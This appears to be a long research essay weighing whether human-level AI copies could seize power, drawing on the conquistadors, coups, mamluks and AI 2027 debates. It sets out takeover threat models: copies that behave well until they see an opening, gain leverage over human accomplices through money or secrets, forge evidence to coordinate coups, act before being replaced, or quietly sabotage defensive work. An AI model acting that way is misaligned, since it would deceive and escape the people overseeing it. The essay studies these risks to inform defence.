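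In 1520 the governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the force and persuaded most of its men to join him. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred unarmed Aztec nobles, and the city rose against them. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to slip away. Aztec warriors killed half of them and thousands of their allies, according to University of Warwick lecture notes. The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and the city fell in August.

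Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. Hennessy reports that only one of the 168, a Greek gunner, was a professional soldier, but half had already served elsewhere in the Americas. This fits Kokotajlo's explanation that the invaders were skilled at conquest because they had practised it. In 1536 the Spaniards' puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

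Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control the main ports of the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. With help from local allies, he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His attack on Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success in saying that he had completed his plan by 1513.

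Robert Clive won a similar victory for the English East India Company by conspiring with one of his opponent's commanders. At Plassey in June 1757 he had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the ruler of Bengal had about 50,000. But Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the Bengali army, and Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting. The Company lost only about two dozen men. It deposed Mir Jafar three years later, and in 1765, after another war, it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian.

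### How a small force grows

In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a newcomer who wins a battle or holds the emperor captive becomes a more believable ruler. The newcomer does not have to defeat every rival at once, because each victory brings in allies for the next battle, some of them former enemies.

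Kokotajlo says Cortés's army was 98 per cent native even while it was fighting the Aztecs. The figures in his original essay imply a higher share, since 1,000 Spaniards would be about 1 per cent of an army with 80,000 native warriors.

A force that recruits like this can grow very quickly. If 500 men triple their number after every victory, they have more than 120,000 after five. The conquistadors defeated empires about ten thousand times their size, though Kokotajlo would have guessed from their equipment that they could beat a force perhaps ten times larger than their own. In the discussion after the talk, a commenter compared this to an epidemic, and Kokotajlo agreed. The commenter's point was that once the invaders' advantage is large enough for each victory to bring in more fighters than are lost, how far they get depends mostly on how many people are left to recruit.

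The same arithmetic makes the early stages of a conquest risky. A force with an 80 per cent chance of winning each battle has only about a one-in-three chance of winning five in a row. Cortés survived a disastrous defeat only because Tlaxcala took him in.

AI copies that won over generals and officials would get weapons without waiting for factories to make them. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end its advisers are in charge. They use the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

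### How much disease explains

The most common objection is that these conquests succeeded mainly because of Old World diseases. Matthew Barnett made this case in reply to Kokotajlo's essay. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and that people there, unlike the Aztecs and Incas, had some immunity to the invaders' diseases. He thought that a country that had lost 90 per cent of its people hardly had a civilisation left, and that even a technologically primitive group with immunity might take it over.

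Kokotajlo replied that losing 90 per cent of its people would make an empire about a tenth as strong. The Spaniards would then have beaten a society a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand, which would still be remarkable. But this assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. Barnett argued that an epidemic also breaks the chain of command, so an empire might lose far more than nine-tenths of its strength. Kokotajlo at first qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories and said that his original claims had been correct.

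The dates partly support Kokotajlo on Mexico. He notes that smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, who had already allied with Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage. The disease also killed many of Cortés's native allies. But it came at a terrible time for the Aztecs, killing Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, while Cortés was preparing to return.

Hennessy calls disease the key factor in the conquest. He cites estimates that Mexico's population fell from 25 million in 1512 to 1.9 million by 1580, and Peru's from 10 million in 1530 to 1.5 million by 1590. Historians disagree widely about the starting figures. Much of the decline came after the capitals had fallen, so the decline better explains how the Spaniards kept control than how they won it.

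Disease mattered earlier in Peru. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, and the civil war Pizarro found was over who would succeed them. Epidemics played no part in Albuquerque's victories or at Plassey. Kokotajlo is therefore probably right that a small force can win without disease, but he should have kept his caveat about disruption, because all four invaders found people already fighting or plotting against one another.

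A pandemic could weaken people without directly harming AI copies, much as smallpox weakened the Spaniards' opponents but largely spared the Spaniards. But the Spaniards could feed themselves if their opponents died, while the copies would still need people to run power stations and repair computers, at least until robots could do it.

### Whose conquest was it?

Some historians doubt that a small force conquered Mexico. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Restall explains the outcome by five factors, starting with epidemic disease. He accepts that Spanish weapons mattered but not that they fully explain the outcome.

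Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and thinks it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. He reports that Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders, rather than the Spaniards, often made the alliances. Stefan Rinke, another historian he reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, and finds that life improved for some of them afterwards, at least for a while.

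This makes Cortés look less impressive, but the case not much more reassuring. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to use the Spaniards against an old enemy, and they received special privileges after the victory, but the Spaniards eventually ruled them too. People could likewise have sensible reasons to accept an AI's help against a rival, win, and then be unable to do without it or get rid of it.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use game theory to study this kind of division. Their model helps explain why groups that face a common threat benefit from uniting, and why whatever threatens them benefits from keeping them apart. Park and Tegmark are concerned about infighting between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its future ones.

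Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards off against one another, since they were badly divided too. He thinks the Spaniards' diplomatic skill is part of the answer. Another part is that more Spaniards kept arriving, while the Tlaxcalans had no such supply of newcomers. Kokotajlo says the conquests were more or less complete without support from home, but Cortés's army in 1521 included many men who had reached Mexico after him. By the end of the century, according to Hennessy, between 200,000 and 250,000 Spaniards had emigrated to the Americas.

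### Where small forces failed

Kokotajlo denies picking only convenient cases. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar conqueror from the same time, and then found Albuquerque. When a listener asked him about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

Other failures were more serious. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, took an army over the snowbound Andes to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, but Dyck writes that a rival Spaniard had got there first. In northern Mexico, Hennessy writes, the Chichimecs fought the Spaniards for 40 years, until the Spaniards gave up on conquest and conciliated them. The Araucanians of southern Chile held out until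 the 1880s.

The Aztec and Inca empires fell within a few years, while many scattered peoples, such as the Araucanians, who had no emperor, held out for generations. An invader who captured an emperor could give orders through officials used to obeying him and collect tribute that people were used to paying.

A modern country resembles both kinds of society. Nobody could rule the United States by kidnapping its president, because another official would take over. But its banks, power companies and government offices rely on a few software and cloud companies, so an attacker who controlled those companies' systems could disrupt all three at once.

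The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks people exaggerate how strong early European forces were. The Asian Review of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, describes his main target as the theory that constant war at home made Europeans better at fighting. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere. RealClearBooks' *Asia Had the Upper Hand* (2019) similarly warns against equating the quick conquests in the Americas with Europe's progress in Asia, where Europeans did not gain a real foothold until the middle of the eighteenth century.

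On this account, Albuquerque showed that a small force could hold valuable ports, but not that it could subdue the large empires inland. His forts are more like the headquarters Karnofsky imagines for AI copies, a base that larger powers don't attack because they would lose too much. Such a base can become dangerous later, as the East India Company's did after Plassey. Once the Company controlled Bengal's taxes, it had the income of a large state and could hire Indian soldiers to conquer the rest of India.

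### Japan after 1853

Japan is the best example of a country that faced much stronger foreigners and adapted in time. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no navy that could stop him. It signed a treaty the next year and accepted more unfavourable ones in 1858. But it then built a modern army, navy and industry, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and never became a colony.

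Kokotajlo, who raised this case himself, suggests that Japan did better than the Aztecs partly because its leaders knew what they were facing. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had kept them informed about the outside world and warned them that Perry was coming. The leaders also knew that Britain had defeated China a decade earlier. Japan had also learned from Europeans before. According to HistoryNet, the Japanese quickly adopted European-style firearms after Portuguese castaways introduced them in the sixteenth century, and built their armies and tactics around the new weapons.

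But Perry wanted ports and trade and did not try to rule Japan. His visit also helped bring down the Japanese government, which lost power in 1868. Japan had about 40 years to adapt between Perry's arrival and its victory over China, while the Aztecs had 28 months between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital. AI copies that thought ten times faster than people might leave people even less time, unless they had reliable AI of their own.

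### What carries over to AI

People can study an AI for as long as they like before they give it any power, whereas the Aztecs and Incas could not study the Spaniards before they arrived. People can test a model thousands of times and read what its copies write. By late 2026 they had also seen AI agents break into Hugging Face. If Kokotajlo is right that the conquistadors won partly because their opponents had never met anyone like them, AI copies would lack one of the conquistadors' main advantages.

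AI copies would know far more than the conquistadors did. Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire, and he depended on an enslaved woman, Malintzin, to interpret for him. The copies would start out speaking every major language, and they would have read about people's laws, history and quarrels.

The copies would also have no bodies. Loyal allies could largely make up for this, as native warriors did almost all the fighting for Cortés, but the copies would be much more vulnerable if their allies turned on them. The Spaniards could fight their way out of Tenochtitlan with swords, and the Company had troops nearby when it deposed Mir Jafar. An accomplice who turned against the copies might only have to switch off a server. To guard against that, the copies would need some hold over the accomplice, such as money or secrets, or enough other servers that losing one did not matter.

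The Spaniards had a home base their opponents could not reach, so the Aztecs could kill Cortés's men but could not stop more ships from leaving Cuba. The copies, by contrast, would begin on computers that people own, in buildings that police can enter. Shutting down one group of copies might still not end the danger if the developer kept running the same model, just as killing every Spaniard in Tenochtitlan would not have stopped the next expedition.

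Kokotajlo also takes the Spaniards' quarrels as a sign that AIs could conquer people while competing fiercely with one another. But very few Spaniards fought for the Aztecs or the Incas, while most AI copies would start out working for people. A hostile group of AIs would have to win over those copies or hide its plans from them. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay on the same analogy, acknowledges that the comparison depends on assumptions that may not hold, including that people fail to align AI and that competing AIs emerge.

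Kokotajlo's cases are good evidence that a conqueror does not have to begin stronger than everyone it will rule. They are weaker evidence that one could take over the whole world, because each conquest covered only one region and no empire has yet ruled everyone.

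## Why no person has taken over the world

Roughly a hundred billion people have lived, many of them gifted, ruthless and ambitious, and none has gained lasting control of everyone. The British Empire, the largest in history, governed about a quarter of the world's people at its height and had mostly broken up fifty years later. This record is probably the best evidence available for the view that human-like AI would be one more strong competitor.

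The fact that no person has taken over the world is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests, because almost no one has tried. Most ambitious people wanted a fortune, a title or a neighbouring province. Serious attempts to rule the whole world may number a few dozen at most, even on a generous definition. Attempts to seize a single country are much more common, and political scientists have counted them.

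### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the country's leader. They checked 14 earlier lists against news reports and other records and found 457 attempts in 94 countries. They counted 227 of these (49.7 per cent) as successful because the plotters held power for at least seven days. Attempts became rarer after a peak in the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded.

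The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and covers 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which it describes as thwarted. Plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of the coups they launched, or in 41 per cent of all cases if the thwarted conspiracies count as failures. Neither dataset can include plotters who gave up before anyone noticed them.

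About half of coup attempts succeed, which is surprisingly high for a crime that can end in execution. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* attributes this partly to the penalties, which make plotters wait until they have some assurance of success. It counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, so the average country faced one about every 25 years. The success rate therefore reflects attempts by insiders who thought the time was right. It is a poor guide to outsiders' chances, though AI copies that behaved well until they saw an opening would also be choosing when to act.

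A coup also captures only one country. Someone with a 50% chance of success in each country would have about a one in a thousand chance of taking ten in a row. Early victories might provide resources for later ones, as they did for Cortés, but they would also warn everyone else.

### Contests over what others expect

The political scientist Naunihal Singh spent 300 hours talking to people who had taken part in ten coup attempts in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

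A hundred officers who each want to be on the winning side would join a coup if they all expected it to succeed, and stay in barracks if they all expected it to fail. Their expectations would determine the outcome, since their weapons and opinions are the same in both cases.

In an interview published in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that an officer's main concern is to avoid a civil war. The plotters therefore have to convince each officer that they will win and that every other officer thinks so too. A radio or television broadcast does this well because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. But an officer who reads a tweet cannot tell who else has seen it, and tweets spread too slowly for a coup, which is over in hours.

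Public opinion matters much less on this account. Most coups are over before civilians can organise. Singh wrote in Good Authority that coups were no less likely to succeed in countries with strong economic growth or democratic government, where he would expect the government to be popular.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's general idea but thinks Singh takes it too far. The idea fits Moscow in 1991, where the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the army was deserting the plotters. The plotters then cancelled their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey. But in Japan in 1936, rebel officers lost once the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and made their broadcast,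 as Singh would advise, but failed after the president responded through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

These cases suggest that plotters also have to silence anyone soldiers would rather obey. *How do Military Coups Fail?* (Defence-in-Depth, 2016) gives the example of Spain in 1981, where a coup collapsed after King Juan Carlos condemned it on television.

AI copies could be good at parts of this, such as contacting every commander in the same minute and forging evidence that the others had already joined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) advises American officials to treat information as a battlefield during a coup, partly because AI makes false reports easier to produce and spread. Speed would help too, since a copy thinking ten times faster than a person could do five days' worth of planning in a twelve-hour crisis.

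But an AI has no rank, and Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. He criticised a video by the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó because the soldiers standing behind Guaidó were too junior to impress anyone. To lead a coup, copies of an AI would need a real general or a convincing imitation of one, and imitations would lose their value once officers learned to distrust any order they could not confirm in person.

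### Armed servants who became masters

Rulers have often tried to protect themselves from coups by relying on soldiers who depended entirely on them. In Egypt, such soldiers ended up ruling the country.

Al-Salih Ayyub's slave soldiers were called mamluks, which means "owned", according to History Today's *Who Were the Mamluks?*. He had good reason to trust them. Levanoni's *Shajar al-Durr* describes how his army deserted him during a campaign in Syria and a cousin imprisoned him. One of his mamluks went to prison with him, and others waited nearby until his release. When al-Salih later became sultan of Egypt, he bought many more, mostly Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and gave them high commands. Rulers of the time usually mixed soldiers of different origins to keep the army loyal, but al-Salih stopped doing this.

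Al-Salih died in November 1249, while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, shared the secret with the official in charge of the mamluks and hid the death until she had secured the throne for al-Salih's son, Turanshah. She and the mamluks hoped that Turanshah would depend on them, but he began giving positions to his own men. When drunk, he would slice the tips off candles with his sword while calling out the names of his father's commanders.

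The mamluks murdered him in 1250, within months of his arrival, and put Shajar al-Durr on the throne. About three months later one of their commanders replaced her, and mamluks went on to rule Egypt until 1517. El-Merheb (2024) argues in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* that the war gave the mamluks their opportunity. They held the French king captive and could present themselves as the country's protectors.

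The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, also turned on rulers who threatened their position. In 1622 they overthrew Osman II, who was said to be planning a new army to replace them, and he was dead within days. In 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had built such an army. Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826, only after spending years winning over their officers and building up an artillery corps willing to fire on them.

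Both groups were loyal for long periods. The mamluks served al-Salih faithfully until he died, and the Janissaries won many wars for sultans who paid them and respected their privileges. Some guards never betrayed their ruler. When a mutinous army sacked Rome in 1527, 147 of the pope's 189 Swiss Guards died while he escaped. They were too few to rule Rome, and they would have gained little from his fall. Guards seem to have been most dangerous when they were the strongest force in the capital and expected the ruler, or his heir, to replace them.

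This pattern still occurs. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)* reports that an elite army unit ousted Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, in October 2025. The same unit had helped bring him to power in 2009.

AI developers replace their models every year or so, as Turanshah and Osman threatened to replace their guards. A misaligned copy that expected its successor to have different aims would have a similar reason to act first, but not yet a similar opportunity, because the mamluks had swords and were already in the sultan's camp. An army that relied on AI to run its drones and communications would put copies in a position closer to the mamluks'. Its commanders could use models from several developers, a precaution like the one al-Salih neglected, but this would fail if the models sided with one another.

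### Revolt after apparent calm

Loyal behaviour is also poor evidence of loyalty when disobedience is dangerous. On 24 November 1989 the Romanian Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led the country for 24 years. Protests broke out in Timișoara in mid-December, and soldiers fired on the crowds. On 21 December Ceaușescu addressed a rally in Bucharest that the party had organised to support him, and people in the crowd began to boo on live television. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter, and on 25 December a firing squad shot him.

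According to the economist Timur Kuran, such revolts come as a surprise because people under a dictatorship hide what they think, so nobody knows how many would join. Small differences can then decide the outcome. Suppose one person in a group of ten would protest alone, a second would join one protester, a third would join two, and so on up to the tenth, who would join nine. The first person sets off the second, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the first would protest alone, even though the two groups would look almost the same in an opinion poll.

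Karnofsky's AI copies, which behave well until they see a chance of winning, could give even less warning than the Romanians did, because copies of one model might all have nearly the same threshold, leaving no early protesters. But if every copy were waiting for a hundred others to move, none would start unless something convinced them all at once, as a broadcast does in a coup. Investigators could test how copies respond to such a signal.

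Romanians also had help that copies of an AI might lack. The soldiers who changed sides were fellow citizens, with families among the people they were supposed to shoot.

### The limits on ambitious people

Several things have stopped people from ruling everyone. They don't all apply to AI, and some apply only at certain stages.

People are roughly equal in ability. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. A single copy of a human-level AI is in much the same position, since any competent technician could switch it off. But a million copies can do more work than any ruler's staff, and no assassin could reach them all.

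Death has ended many conquests. Alexander the Great died at 32, and his generals fought over his empire for decades. Even when a regime survives its founder, the next leader often changes it. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later. Software does not age, and a saved copy can replace one that is lost, so people living under an AI ruler could not rely on its death to end its rule.

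An AI would have less time to take power than a human plotter. An ambitious lieutenant can wait twenty years to become a general, whereas a model might be in service for only a year or two. It would have to act early, escape, or pass its plan on to a successor that might not carry it out.

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and keep order, and those people can refuse. This limit applies only partly to AI, because copies of an AI could staff offices, write propaganda and watch millions of cameras. But in 2026 people still did most of the world's physical work, including guarding and repairing the machines that AI runs on. The limit will weaken as robots take over that work.

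Rivals usually combine against anyone who becomes too powerful. European states formed seven coalitions against revolutionary France and Napoleon before they finally defeated him in 1815. Rivals would probably combine against a hostile AI too, but the early coalitions against Napoleon lost, and an AI's rivals might not get as many attempts.

Detection stops many plots before they are carried out. Thwarted conspiracies make up about a quarter of the events in the Cline Center's coup data, but that share is unreliable. Nobody can count the plots that stayed hidden, and governments invent some conspiracies to justify repression, which is partly why Powell and Thyne left conspiracies out of their own data. Detection should constrain AI more than it constrains people, at least at first, because copies of an AI have to communicate through machines that somebody else owns and can record, while human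 plotters can talk in private.

Large empires are hard to hold together. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk on the conquistadors, a listener asked why no empire had covered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. One answer was that messages take longer to cross a larger empire, and its people have less reason to stick together as their enemies grow weaker and more distant. A commenter added that premodern empires tended to stop growing at about 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split in a war of succession within a generation.

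That limit was not absolute. The Manchus, a small ethnic group from the north-east, took over China in the seventeenth century, when it had well over 100 million inhabitants, and ruled it until 1912. Slow communication cannot fully explain the limit, since Britain lost most of its empire long after the telegraph had connected it. Its subjects no longer accepted its rule, and it could not afford to force them.

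Controlling the whole world by force would take a very large army. A common military rule of thumb is that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. For 8.2 billion people that comes to 164 million, several times the number of soldiers in the world. Copies of an AI could reduce that number with surveillance, and copies with the same aims would make more reliable governors than rulers' ambitious relatives did. But they would still need many robots or human recruits.

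But this limit applies only to a conqueror who wants to govern people. Empires usually needed their subjects alive, working and paying taxes. An AI that no longer needed people would not have to win their consent or keep order among them.

These limits would therefore constrain AI most at the start of a takeover, when it still has to hide, recruit helpers and avoid uniting its rivals. Limits that have brought down established rulers, such as old age and quarrelling heirs, would constrain it much less. The human record offers some reassurance that a takeover would be hard to start, but little that people could outlast one.

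### The missing record of attempts on all humanity

There is little historical evidence about attempts to kill everyone, because hardly anyone has made one. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* says that the number of able, charismatic and methodical people who have patiently tried to wipe out humanity is zero or close to it. The lack of attempts reflects what people want, since anyone who killed all of humanity would also kill their own friends and family, and usually themselves.

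The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest. Nielsen writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the cult tried to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly all humans. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and a lot of money. Its biological weapons failed, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The police then arrested its leaders.

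Aum's failure shows that such weapons were difficult for that group at that time. A single attempt is almost useless for estimating how often such attacks would succeed, since an attack with a 90 per cent chance of working would still fail one time in ten. If 300 attempts had all failed, we could be fairly confident that the chance of success was below about 1 per cent, but humanity has no such record.

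In the comments on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one reader pointed out that very few attempts to destroy particular groups have succeeded. The reply was that the successes are a stronger reason for pessimism than the failures are for optimism. In the 1750s the Qianlong emperor of China ordered the destruction of the Dzungars, a Central Asian people, and his armies and smallpox wiped them out as a nation. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists in the government organised the killing of at least half a million Tutsi, most of those in the country, in about a hundred days. Many of the killers used machetes. The genocide ended when a rebel army defeated the government.

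These killers were ordinary people who needed no exceptional intelligence or new weapons, but they did need a state, or something like one, and much weaker victims. An attack on all of humanity would differ in both respects, because the attackers would face every government and army in the world. However, the victims could not hope for rescue from outside, which saved the surviving Tutsi.

Nielsen expects the danger from small groups to grow as science advances. He thinks somebody will probably discover a "recipe for ruin" eventually, meaning a cheap and simple way for a few people with ordinary skills to do catastrophic damage. He says nobody knows of one today, but he thinks an AI far more capable than people would speed up its discovery. Human-like AI might also speed it up, though less, by adding millions of competent researchers.

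Whether an AI would want to kill everyone is a separate question, but an AI that wanted to would not share the attachments that have kept almost all capable people from trying. It would still have to wait until it no longer needed human workers.

### People who use AI to seize power

Human plotters have plenty of motive, but one of the main things that stops them is that a coup normally requires many people's help. AI could remove that obstacle. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI in place of those people to seize a country, even a well-established democracy.

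The report describes three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI that obeyed him personally, so that nobody was left to refuse an illegal order. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to him, and those models might later end up running weapons or government systems. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons while everyone else fell behind.

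The first route requires no more than human ability. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 hesitated because they doubted their troops would obey, and Ceaușescu fell once his army stopped protecting him. Soldiers who always obeyed might have saved both the Moscow coup and Ceaușescu. AI soldiers and officials would therefore make a coup easier even if they were less clever than the people they replaced. The third route depends much more on AI that is better than people, or on a very large advantage in numbers.

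*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's hacking-capable Mythos models, predicts that other companies will probably match their abilities, and that models anyone can download eventually will too. A much smaller group could then disrupt a country by attacking important computer systems at the right moment. But if Singh is right, a coup would also require the attackers to make soldiers and officials expect them to win, and people can't tell from a power cut whom to obey.

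Forethought's main remedies would restore the old check on power. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as some soldiers do, and let outside experts test models for hidden loyalties. Governments could ensure that no one person controls all the AI in their armed forces. An AI's refusal would protect people only if a leader could not retrain it, and retraining AI is easier than retraining an army.

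A human coup of this kind could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the report argues that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it with the job and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. Al-Salih Ayyub took a similar but smaller risk when he stopped mixing his troops, which left his son with no other soldiers to turn to.

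## Whether defenders with AI could keep up

Unlike Turanshah, people facing hostile AI could turn to other AI for help, and Barak and Edelman expect them to. Grace added in a 2022 essay that human-level ability keeps rising because people's tools keep improving. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She allowed that AI might still have a large advantage in some important tasks.

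Barak and Edelman compare AI safety with how societies deal with crime. Locks prevent burglary, prison deters it, and a good upbringing makes people less inclined to try it. AI safety researchers have mostly worked on the equivalent of upbringing, because they expected AI to be too powerful for locks or punishment. Barak and Edelman doubt that it will be, which is more reasonable if the AI is human-like. A lock that keeps out skilled professionals would also keep out any single copy of such an AI, though a million copies could each try a different lock.

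### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed this argument in July 2025. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published that spring. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI wins the trust of its company and the US government, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin accepted most of the story for the sake of argument, but not this ending.

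His main objection was to the assumption that the attackers' technology would advance quickly while everyone else's defences barely improved. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against disease. He would rather "armor the sheep", meaning make everyone harder to harm, than "hunt down all the wolves", which requires a powerful central authority that a hostile AI could take over. He also wanted people to have AI that ran on their own computers and was loyal to them. He thought people could prevent a clean victory for the AI, though he did not expect them to win one themselves.

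Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. He thought protective defences were better where possible, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people rarely build defences in advance. He noted that chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and nobody had first built an AI to talk them out of it.

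The AI in *AI 2027* is far cleverer than people. If Buterin is right that people could resist even that AI, they should do better against AI that is only faster and more numerous than they are.

### Whose side the defenders' AI would be on

The most serious reply is Karnofsky's, that the defenders' AIs might share the attackers' aims. The researcher Abram Demski applied it to Buterin's filters and sensors, which AI would have to design. If the best AIs were allied against people, they could fail to produce these defenses or produce poor versions. Having more AI companies might not help much, since they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

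Tom Davidson suggested that a company could catch this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would draw the right conclusion. He said that outside experts could already list reforms that would limit OpenAI's power, and the public did not treat OpenAI's failure to adopt them as proof of bad intentions. A hostile AI could likewise work hard on impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

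Davidson's test should work better on human-like AI than on the AI in the scenario, because human experts could understand the work and notice what was missing. But someone would have to pay for the experts, and Davidson thought a company in a race was unlikely to make the effort.

Hostile AIs might also betray one another. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. A commenter answered that one of them might do better by siding with people, who could offer it 80 per cent of the future's resources instead of the third it would get from a three-way split. Others doubted that people would credibly offer that much or could enforce a deal against a superintelligence. People could bargain more safely with human-like copies, for example by paying them in stages and keeping control of the computers the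 copies ran on.

### What a lead of six months is worth

Kokotajlo thinks friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose, because the leader might find a strategy it had missed or sabotage its work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a careful company by more than three months. Davidson answered that a takeover would probably require years of building factories and other infrastructure, so a rival six months behind would have time to respond.

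Their disagreement depends partly on how fast the number of AI agents grows. If the number each side can run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the world in 2026, a rival six months behind has a little under half as many as the leader. If AI doing its own research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year, the rival would have a tenth as many. The first gap looks manageable for a defender who also has police, armies and the legal right to switch machines off, but the second might not be.

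In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best models on sale. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, five days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. The leading companies also had stronger unreleased models, so their lead was longer than public comparisons suggested.

Open-weight models were already good at hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent.

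### What equal access does for each side

Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and an AI search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If the program's makers do nothing, an attacker with the same AI will find about 90. If the makers search first and fix what they find, about ten flaws will remain, and an attacker searching independently will find about nine of them. Two more independent searches by the makers would cut the attacker's chance of finding any flaw to about 9 per cent. An attacker who used the same model in the same way would do worse, because that search would tend to miss the same flaws the makers had missed.

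Real flaws are not equally easy to find, so the later searches would help less than this. The makers also have to get their fixes to users. The open-weight model that attacked Firefox worked from fixes that had not yet reached users, so the defenders' own work helped it. Equal access therefore favours defenders if they search early and update quickly, but otherwise it favours attackers.

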